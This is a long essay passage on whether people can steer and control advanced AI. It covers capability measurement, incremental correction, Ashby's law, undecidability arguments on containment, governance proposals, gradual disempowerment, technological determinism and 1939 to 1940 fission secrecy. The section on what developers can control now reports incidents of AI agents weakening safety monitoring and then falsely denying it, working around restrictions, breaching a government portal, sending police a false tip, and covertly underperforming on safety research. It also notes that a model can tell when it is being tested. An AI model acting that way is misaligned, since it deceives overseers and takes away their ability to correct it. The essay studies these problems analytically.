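Outsiders have often judged a model's power by the amount of computation used to train it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms account for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates have typically been too high. The error has practical consequences because California's 2025 law on frontier AI used 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for the models it covers. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.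 Outsiders can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm is new knowledge, which Popper said nobody can predict.

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published a different measure, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Since early 2026, the loss has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 through 2025.

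The earlier, flatter part of the curve is a reason for caution about this apparent acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss, though they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, which loss does not capture. Anyone steering by loss alone would have noticed hardly any progress in the years when models learned to reason through difficult problems. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Yudkowsky's more basic complaint was that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

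METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, which is closer to what people care about. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. This progress makes measurement harder. If three people attempt a 27-hour task to establish how long it takes, METR must pay for 81 hours of skilled work, and once models beat the people, METR has less to compare them with.

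The details of the analysis matter more as models near the limit of the tests. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for older ones changed less. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If so, a steady rate of doubling means that real progress has sped up since models passed 30 minutes.

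The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That is about 1.2 doublings, so at the current rate it would move the forecast date for a given ability by only a little over four months.

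A mismatch between tests and real work would matter much more. The 33-fold gap that Naam found between projections and OpenAI's own use of AI is about five doublings, or a delay of about a year and a half. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the projections from June to October. If so, the delay is getting longer.

Researchers are weakest at measuring AI's judgment. Training and testing both work best when a computer can check the answer. A good choice of research direction may take months to show results, and there is no correct answer to check it against. In one of METR's new tests, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. That result is useful, but a few such tests are weak evidence of how soon AI could direct its own research.

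Better access would help only up to a point. METR staff who studied Anthropic from the inside found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure about it.

### Correcting as you go

Perhaps steering doesn't need much foresight. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959) that good policy rarely comes from a complete plan. In the textbook method, officials rank their aims, list every option, work out all the consequences and choose the best. Lindblom thought nobody could do this for a complicated problem. He wrote that officials actually compare a few options that differ slightly from present policy, try one and then adjust it. They can overlook some consequences because they can deal with them in the next step. Small steps also don't require predictions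 beyond anyone's knowledge, and each one lets officials test the prediction behind the last.

Popper had recommended something similar, which he called piecemeal engineering, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted it with utopian engineering, the attempt to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. He accepted plans for single institutions, such as health insurance, because if one goes wrong the damage is limited and people can adjust the plan. Reformers who change everything at once cannot tell which change caused which result.

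Collingridge's own answer to his dilemma was similar. Since people will make mistakes about a new technology, they should prefer options that let them find mistakes early and correct them easily. For example, a company might release a new model to a few users first and keep the old one running so that everyone can go back to it.

Steering may be possible even when experts can't predict far ahead, just as a driver in fog can stay on the road by going slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. Steering this way requires accurate, timely feedback, and it doesn't help a group that wants to settle everything at the start.

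The political scientist Yehezkel Dror pointed out in 1964 that muddling through is suitable only when present policies are mostly satisfactory and when both the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same from year to year. A technological discontinuity breaks the last two conditions almost by definition.

The method fails when people cannot correct the first serious error. Suppose developers take fifty steps, each with a 20% chance of a mistake they can repair. They will make about ten mistakes and may end up with a better system because of them. Now suppose each step also carries a 1% chance of a mistake nobody can repair. The chance of getting through all fifty steps without one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, and skill at repairing the other mistakes does not improve that chance. Developers could improve it only by making irreparable mistakes less likely or by taking fewer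 of the steps that risk them.

Small failures can reduce the danger if they come first and have the same causes as the large ones. An engineer who finds cracks in one bridge can inspect the others before any fall. But some faults may appear only once an AI system is powerful enough for them to be disastrous, and its builders would have to foresee those.

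## Can people keep control of something more capable than they are?

People may be able to control a machine even if they can't foresee what it will do, provided they can watch it and respond in time. In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, found a limit on this kind of control. Under his law of requisite variety, a controller needs enough different responses to deal with the different things that can go wrong.

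### Counting responses

Suppose that any of six currents may catch a raft, all equally likely, and that the guide knows two strokes. Each combination of current and stroke takes the raft to a particular landing:

| Current | Left stroke | Right stroke |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | D |
| 4 | D | C |
| 5 | E | F |
| 6 | F | E |

The guide sees the current before choosing one of the two strokes, and can always bring the raft to one of three landings, A, C or E. Each stroke reaches a given landing in only one current, so the two strokes can reach it in at most two of the six currents. Under any strategy, the raft will therefore end up at three or more different landings across the six currents. To reach the same landing every time, the guide would need six strokes.

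Ashby expressed the law in terms of entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. For n equally likely possibilities, H is log₂ n. The law is:

H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(responses)

The six currents have an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A choice between two strokes can remove at most 1 bit, so at least 1.58 bits remain, which is the uncertainty among three equally likely landings. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1958) relates the law to Claude Shannon's theorem about how much noise a correction channel can remove.

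The formula assumes that if the controller always does the same thing, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. It also describes the best case, so a guide who notices the current too late or makes the wrong strokes will do worse than the best result the limit allows.

The first assumption often fails because the surroundings absorb some disturbances before anyone has to respond. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* therefore subtracts another term, K, to account for this buffering. If a dam shuts out currents 3 to 6, a guide with two strokes can reach landing A every time. The same page describes a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements but still finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment.

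Ashby's law does not prove that people cannot control a superintelligence, even if it could do more things than they have responses for. The law is about the number of possibilities rather than intelligence, and it includes only those that change an outcome someone cares about. A locked door defeats a thousand different plans for leaving a room, but it is no longer enough when whoever is inside can pick the lock or persuade someone to open it.

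People can also increase their own variety. Ashby thought a well-organised team of n people might handle n times as much as one person. AI assistants could add far more, provided people can trust them.

Conant and Ashby (1970) showed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. By "model" they meant that the regulator's responses correspond to the system's states. A thermostat meets this condition by reacting to a room's temperature and ignoring everything else about the room. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out controlling a superintelligence that nobody understands. People would need to track only the features that matter for their safety, though they may not know which features those are.

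### A safety test for every program

A different argument concerns checking a machine before anyone turns it on. It starts from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given computer program, run on any given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Suppose someone writes a perfect checker. It is then possible to write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if the prediction is "loops". The checker is wrong about this program, so it was not perfect.

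*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no test can tell, for every program, whether it will harm people. When a harmful action is added to the end of a harmless program, the combined program does harm only if the original one stops. A test for harm would therefore also solve the halting problem, the problem of telling whether any given program will stop, which is known to be unsolvable.

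For example, a program might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and launch a missile if it finds one. To determine whether this program is dangerous, a test would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture that no such number exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can always stop such a machine when it would do harm and let it act when it would not.

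The main reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. It argues that the proof rules out a method that works for every possible program, but engineers only need one that works for the program they are building. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Builders could also design a superintelligence so that it does not run arbitrary programs.

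Alfonseca and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They accepted that engineers can prove things about restricted software, such as train-scheduling programs, but thought a machine able to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. CSER answered that real problems are not arbitrary either. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but has reasons for choosing which ones.

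The proof rules out a controller that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. Another option is a controller that refuses any program it cannot verify as harmless. This keeps the system safe but makes it less useful, because the controller will also block some harmless programs.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no general test of alignment is possible and propose building systems from parts already proved to be aligned. In their simplest design, the model always finishes running, and a "judge" program checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. This takes much less computation than testing every input beforehand, because even a 100-bit input has about 10³⁰ possible values. If the model is run in a loop, as an agent, the whole system may never stop, so Melo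 and colleagues would also force it to reach a final state after a limited number of steps.

The design still requires someone to write a judge, a program that correctly recognises harm, and Melo and colleagues say this would be the main obstacle in practice. An answer about drug doses may save one patient and kill another, depending on facts that neither the model nor the judge has. This is a serious problem regardless of Turing's proof about halting.

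A puzzle about tiny programs illustrates both sides of the dispute. In an earlier version of their paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) discussed "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. The busy beaver with five internal states was still unknown, because researchers had not managed to analyze about 40 of the candidates. No method can find the busy beaver for every size, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. Even so, it took decades to understand programs that fit on an index card, and a modern AI model has billions of adjustable numbers or more.

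In the 2021 version, Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could bring the error rate as close to zero as anyone likes, but never to zero. Their proof therefore rules out a guarantee of control, but leaves open how much control people can have. In the 2016 version, they point out that people open phone apps even though nobody has proved that doing so won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but that doubt does not follow from the theorem.

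### Yampolskiy's broader case

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and a 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy combines results from many fields to argue that nobody can fully control an AI more intelligent than people. In his view, its makers could not predict all its decisions, because anyone who could would be as intelligent as the AI. They could not fully understand its explanations. They also could not verify it completely, because they would also have to verify whatever they used to check it.

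Yampolskiy's most interesting argument distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over when it can do so safely. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for instructions, and takes the passenger to the gym because it has decided that exercise would be good for them. A car that obeys literally will carry out foolish orders, but letting it act on its own judgment takes control away from the passenger. At the far end of the scale, an AI would rule people, and they would depend on its goodwill.

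Yampolskiy is right that safety and obedience can conflict, but they need not conflict in every decision. A passenger in a self-driving car could let it choose the route and keep a brake that always works. People usually manage experts whose work they cannot follow in detail the same way, by delegating some decisions and keeping control of others.

Many of his other results show only that perfection is impossible. *On Controllability of AI* itself notes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result only for arbitrary programs. It supports the claim that people could not keep a powerful AI in an isolated environment by citing a general consensus among researchers, which is evidence of what they expect, not a proof. More proofs that perfect control is impossible would not tell us how often imperfect control would fail. Most operations go well, for example, even though hospitals cannot fully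 predict or verify what their surgeons do.

Yampolskiy answers that a surgeon's mistake kills one patient, while a superintelligence makes vast numbers of decisions and one mistake might kill everyone. Small chances of an irreparable mistake add up, as in the earlier example of fifty development steps. But the total risk depends on how many decisions could cause a disaster, and people may be able to limit that number.

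### Understanding the machine or limiting it

Two 2026 papers take nearly opposite approaches to control. The main remedy in one is to limit what a machine can do. The other argues that oversight fails once people cannot follow what they are overseeing.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those who are governed have roughly similar minds. Legislators can supervise a central bank even though its staff know much more about money. They can see whether inflation is on target, ask their own economists about the bank's explanations, and replace its leaders.

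Rost then imagines a superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty, and assumes that it at least tries to do its job. People might see the results but be unable to tell what caused them, and they might not understand its explanations. It could also influence the statistics they use to judge it. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot currently see, which better tools may reveal, from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. Only the second kind is a permanent obstacle, and nobody knows how much of a superintelligence's reasoning would be of that kind.

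Adding safeguards may achieve less than it seems to, because separate safeguards may fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that three checks each miss 10% of serious errors. If they fail independently, only one serious error in a thousand will get past all three. But if all three rely on overseers who don't understand the machine, an error that gets past one check will probably get past the others too. In the worst case, all three miss the same errors, and the failure rate is still one in ten.

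Rost tests the imagined arrangement against six conditions, including accountability and whether people could correct it or shut it down, and finds that the gap in ability itself makes it fail four of them. Better institutions might fix two of these failures: the gradual expansion of the machine's role and the danger of relying on a single system. Rost thinks the other two, which concern public justification and people's power to contest decisions, need new political theory.

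An obvious objection is that a machine defined as beyond human understanding is bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that central banks, sentencing software and emergency powers get mixed results under the same standards. This is a fair defence of the standards, but the conclusion about superintelligence still follows largely from how Rost describes it.

People can also sometimes check work they cannot follow. A mathematician can trust a proof too long for anyone to read if a small, well-understood program has verified every step. This works because mathematics has an exact standard of correctness, which treaties and economic policies lack.

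Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, focuses on what a system can act on and what it knows. Luuk expresses a system's effect on the world as IKC + KC + C, where I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is the range of actions open to the system, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Luuk calls C "control", meaning the system's power over the world rather than people's ability to control the system.

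Suppose a system has intelligence I = 1, K = 0.5 and range of action C = 0.2. Its effect is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. Halving its intelligence only reduces this to 0.35, while halving its range of action reduces it to 0.2. This difference follows from the formula's design, because C appears in all three terms. Luuk put it there because even a brilliant system has no effect if it cannot act or communicate, whereas an unremarkable ruler with an army can do enormous damage.

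Luuk also doubts that intelligence can replace experiments. Archimedes could not have discovered relativity, however clever he was, because he lacked centuries of mathematics and observation. In Luuk's simulations, agents search for discoveries by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent picks the most promising hypothesis more often, but every agent needs the same time to run a given test. An agent that deliberately picks the best hypothesis 90% of the time, and otherwise chooses at random, can be at most nine times as fast as one that deliberately picks it 10% of the time. When each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

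Required approvals slowed the most capable agents proportionally more than the others. In a purely digital setting, they cut the 90% agent's advantage over the 10% agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. An agent that wastes little time on bad ideas spends a larger share of its time waiting for approval.

The simulations leave out ways in which intelligence might save time. A better scientist may design one experiment that replaces ten, or run a hundred at once. Luuk concedes that purely digital settings are the weak spot, because experiments there run at computer speed and a system may act before anyone can respond. Luuk suggests putting "physics in the loop", for example by requiring a physical key or approval from two people before a critical action, but expects companies to face commercial pressure to remove such delays.

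Rost's problem returns when someone has to decide whether to approve a request. A person who doesn't understand the request can refuse it, which makes the system less useful, or approve it blindly, which makes the approval worthless. Luuk's approach therefore works best for limits that require no judgement, such as a cap on bank transfers or a laboratory machine that won't start without a key. Like the dam in the raft example, these limits reduce what people have to respond to. They help much less with a plan that does harm without breaking any rule. A company that asks a superintelligence for a new medicine wants a plan that its own chemists could not have produced, so they may not be able to spot its flaws.

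### What developers can control now

In May 2026, more than a hundred people from universities, governments and AI companies in 13 countries met in Singapore to set priorities for AI safety research. They thought that AI systems could not yet escape human control altogether, but that evidence of behaviour that undermines control was growing. They also agreed that several basic problems remain unsolved:

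- Tests can reveal bad behaviour, but developers have no established way to estimate with confidence the worst that a model might do.
- Some models can tell when someone is testing them and may behave differently as a result.
- Mathematical proofs of safety are not yet practical for the most capable models.
- Methods that let weaker systems supervise stronger ones, such as having two AIs debate each other, may not work for superhuman systems.
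- Companies already use AI to oversee other AI, but nobody has verified that the overseers are themselves aligned.

The last problem is a reason to doubt that AI assistants will give people the variety of responses that Ashby's law requires. If the assistants share a fault with the system they watch, they add responses, but not the ones needed to control that system.

Reports from 2026 show these gaps in practice. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of its agents breached an Australian government health-data portal, but the government didn't hear about it until September. OpenAI later described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. The company said the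 cause could be harmless persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and Anthropic detected and reported it about two months later. Anthropic judged the overall impact to be minimal. Both companies suspended some of their work in response to incidents that year.

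None of these incidents shows an AI trying to seize power. The time it took to discover some of them matters more for steering AI, since people cannot correct a mistake they haven't noticed.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports a less visible failure. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as research on AI capabilities, but about 10% when it described the work as safety research. The difference grew during training, and an earlier model showed almost none. The underperformance was linked to the model's ethical doubts about the work, which sometimes involved teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases, but the model did worse work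 without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

This is a problem for any plan to have AI do most of the work of aligning its successors, as OpenAI's Superalignment team intended. If a researcher refuses an assignment, others can take it over, but a researcher who quietly does it badly may convince everyone that a good method doesn't work.

Developers can sometimes greatly reduce bad behaviour from one model to the next. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its limits in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered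 that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. The improvement may be real, but how a model behaves when it suspects a test is a poor guide to how it behaves otherwise.

### Losing control while every system obeys

Suppose that developers solve all these problems and every AI does what its owner wants. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could still lose control of their future, step by step, without any AI rebelling or seizing power.

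They argue that institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, but also because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and spread ideas. Anyone an institution needs can put pressure on it by striking, refusing to pay or leaving. If AI can do the work more cheaply, institutions need people less, and this pressure weakens.

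A company might first let AI draft its decisions, then approve them without much thought, and finally stop requiring human approval because competitors move faster without it. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to worry about its citizens' wages, and one with automated police and soldiers has less reason to fear their anger. People could lose control this way without anyone wanting it, because each change may be sensible for whoever makes it, and those who refuse may lose business or military strength to those who don't.

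The changes also reinforce each other. People who lose economic power have less political influence to protect what they have left, and companies that gain from automation can spend more on shaping laws and opinions. Ashby's law also describes this loss of influence, because citizens end up with fewer effective responses to what governments and companies do.

One reply is that obedient AI would also help people see the danger and prevent it. Voters could ask AI for honest advice about where a policy is leading, and use it to organise opposition. They could vote to tax AI companies or to give every citizen a share of the profits. People without economic power also do not always lose out. Retired people do little paid work, but many governments treat them generously.

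This reply shows that disempowerment is not inevitable, but competition remains a problem. A company may know where automation is leading and still be unable to afford to stop before its rivals do. Retired people also vote, and many younger voters expect to need a pension themselves, so retirees' position depends on elections that still decide who governs. Taxes and shared ownership could work for the same reason, if people introduce them while governments still depend on their votes, work and money.

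## Have people ever changed the course of a powerful technology?

Taxes on AI companies and limits on automation will help only if people can change the course of a technology that makes its users richer or more powerful. The founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work, don't think anyone can. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people decide now.

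### The case for a fixed course

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, whereas many people picture it as a ship's captain who chooses a destination and steers around storms. In their comparison, people can put up barriers, such as bans on some inventions, but the water still reaches the valley floor.

The argument starts from how inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses. Once everything an invention needs is available, someone usually makes it soon, and often several people do at once. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to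 train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later.

Because of simultaneous invention, one inventor can rarely hold back a technology by refusing to work on it, though most of its inventors refusing together might. Suppose ten teams are working separately on an invention, and each has a 30% chance of succeeding within five years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If one team gives up, the chance only falls to 96%, but if eight give up, it falls to 51%.

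Barnett and colleagues also cite civilisations that developed separately as evidence that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than ten thousand years, yet both had irrigation, cities with street grids, currency and tax collectors.

Skeptics accept that some restrictions have worked, but think these were easy cases. Governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas can also generate electricity. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, and the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the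 internet.

Human cloning is a harder case for Barnett and colleagues, because it has been feasible for about a generation and nobody is known to have done it. They reply that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a real competitive advantage. Their final claim is therefore narrower than the picture of the stream suggests. They argue that people may delay or regulate a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", but cannot prevent it. They think AI is such a technology, since a machine could in principle do any job.

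### Replies to Mechanize

Drago's *Technocalvinism* answers the essay point by point. The title compares the essay's argument to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that works for individual people, so each side has a business that would benefit if its view were right.

A society can have everything it needs for an invention and still not make it or use it. According to Drago, the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The lack of suitable animals, which some historians give as the reason, doesn't fully explain this, because people can push wheelbarrows. The Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs instead of harnessing them to carts. The ancient Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as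 complicated again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

These examples refute the idea that every society follows the same path. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim, because a civilisation can go without carts for centuries if none of its neighbours has them either.

Drago also argues that nothing could count as evidence against Mechanize's theory, because its defenders can call any technology that arrives inevitable and say that any technology that doesn't arrive lacked overwhelming advantages. Determinists could answer this by naming in advance the technologies whose advantages are overwhelming. Barnett and colleagues do name one, AI, which makes their theory testable, but the world would have to live with the result.

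Renewable energy is Drago's main example of successful steering. Governments and investors supported solar and wind power while they were still too expensive to compete, and manufacturers learned to make them cheaply. Drago calls this differential technological development, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others so that a safer substitute or a defence arrives in time. This is similar to the "selective support" that Yudkowsky recommended in 2001. But making solar and wind cheap took decades, and the world still burned more fossil fuel in 2024 than in any earlier year.

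Drago adds that AI arrived early because of particular choices. Google published the design behind modern language models, and donors who expected no return promised OpenAI a billion dollars. Barnett and colleagues could accept this, because they deny only that people can prevent AI, not that people can hurry it. Their essay ends by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". If that is worth doing, people have at least some control over the timing, which may matter a great deal. A ten-year delay may give people the time they need to make a technology safe, even if it doesn't prevent the technology forever.

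Another reply is that a few people at the right moment can matter more than millions at other times. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when a Soviet submarine was under attack from depth charges, Vasili Arkhipov refused to agree to fire its nuclear torpedo.

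Petrov and Arkhipov may each have prevented a nuclear war, though neither could have stopped nuclear weapons from being developed. Nobody had picked them for these roles, and it would have been hard to guess beforehand whose judgement would matter. Such unequal influence can also do harm, since a more nervous officer in Petrov's place could have helped to start a war. These cases are good evidence that small groups can change the outcome, but they don't show that a group can plan to be in a position to do so.

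Some critics accept much of the determinist case but dispute what follows from it. The essay *human agency at stake* agrees that automation is inevitable, but argues that people can still decide who owns it and who benefits. *Water Above the Ocean*, whose author also leans towards determinism, compares how countries left the British Empire. Britain could not have held on to any of them forever, but people had good reason to care how independence came. Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

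### When competition decides

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe published a typology that helps sort out this dispute. He treated technological determinism as a family of claims, some about how far technology develops independently of what people want and others about how strongly it shapes society. For example, a person can believe that cars transformed cities without believing that their invention was inevitable.

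Dafoe thought determinists and their opponents could both be right, depending mainly on the scale they look at. Someone who studies one laboratory for a year sees arguments, accidents and choices, but over five centuries and across continents, they would see the same useful machines spreading nearly everywhere.

He also proposed a mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism. Societies try different technologies and ways of organising themselves. Those that adopt the most powerful ones grow richer, win wars or attract imitators, while those that refuse fall behind and may lose their independence. Eventually the powerful technologies are everywhere, even if most people would have preferred to do without them.

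Japan's rulers, for example, restricted gun-making and most foreign trade in the seventeenth century, and they could maintain these limits for two hundred years because no nearby enemy was strong enough to take advantage. Then, in 1853, the United States sent warships to demand trade. About fifty years later, Japan had a modern navy and used it to defeat Russia.

On this account, determinism is most plausible when rivals compete hard and a technology quickly makes its owners stronger or richer. People have more choice when the advantage is small or slow, when a substitute exists, or when rivals can check that the others are holding back too. Physicists and biologists have tried to restrain powerful technologies in both kinds of situation.

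### Keeping fission secret

In December 1938, researchers discovered that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released enough neutrons to cause two more, the number of splits would double with every generation. After 80 generations there would be 2⁸⁰ splits, or about 10²⁴, which is roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. If each split caused fewer than one more on average, the reaction would die out. Whether anyone could build a bomb therefore depended partly on how many neutrons each split released.

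The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs his attempts to keep research results on them from Nazi Germany. In February 1939 Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, and suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. He said a cable would follow if they agreed on anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about his own uranium research but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French team published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

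Szilard and his friends then made a better plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and the editor of the main American physics journal agreed, as did Niels Bohr, despite his doubts.

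Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away. They doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented agreement proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees without much standing. If others published first, Joliot's team might lose the credit and their funding. An American news service had wrongly reported that a team in Washington had announced the same discovery. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official history from 1945, Smyth likewise blames a publication by Americans who had not yet joined the agreement.

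In April 1939 the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, somewhat above the true figure of about 2.5. Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments. Szilard's effort to keep such results secret needed every team to cooperate, which Yudkowsky later called a unanimous strategy, so one small team could defeat it by publishing. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history page, self-censorship largely collapsed at this point.

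A year later the attempt at secrecy succeeded. Szilard withheld a paper on how to build a reactor, then asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. The measurement meant that graphite, which is cheap, could slow neutrons down enough for a reactor to work. Fermi lost his temper at the request, but kept the result secret after the head of his department asked him to. German scientists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon would not work, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of.

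In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, because they had not seen how it was connected with fission. Other physicists protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April, and Weart dates it to around the beginning of June. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publications on fission, without government help.

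Secrecy worked in 1940 because war had made physicists willing to withhold their results, and because all their papers went through a few journals. Its effect on Germany is less certain. Weart says only that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and the German project had other problems, including too little money and support. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

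Szilard also helped speed up the technology he feared. In 1939 he drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb, which led to the first American government committee on uranium. The main reason for hurrying was the fear that Germany would build a bomb first, but by the end of the war the Germans had not even built a working reactor. Competition can speed up a technology even when the rival is far behind, if the people racing against it don't know that.

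### Advice from inside the Manhattan Project

By June 1945 the United States had nearly finished its first bombs. Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, wrote to the government about what to do with them. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the country for only a few years, because Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and a country that large was likely to have its own uranium. It also argued that a bigger stockpile would not make the United States safe, because an enemy who feared losing a long war would be tempted to strike first.

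Franck and colleagues therefore recommended showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, and then seeking an agreement on international control. They thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for such an agreement. They argued that even someone who expected an arms race anyway should want to delay revealing the bomb to lengthen the American lead.

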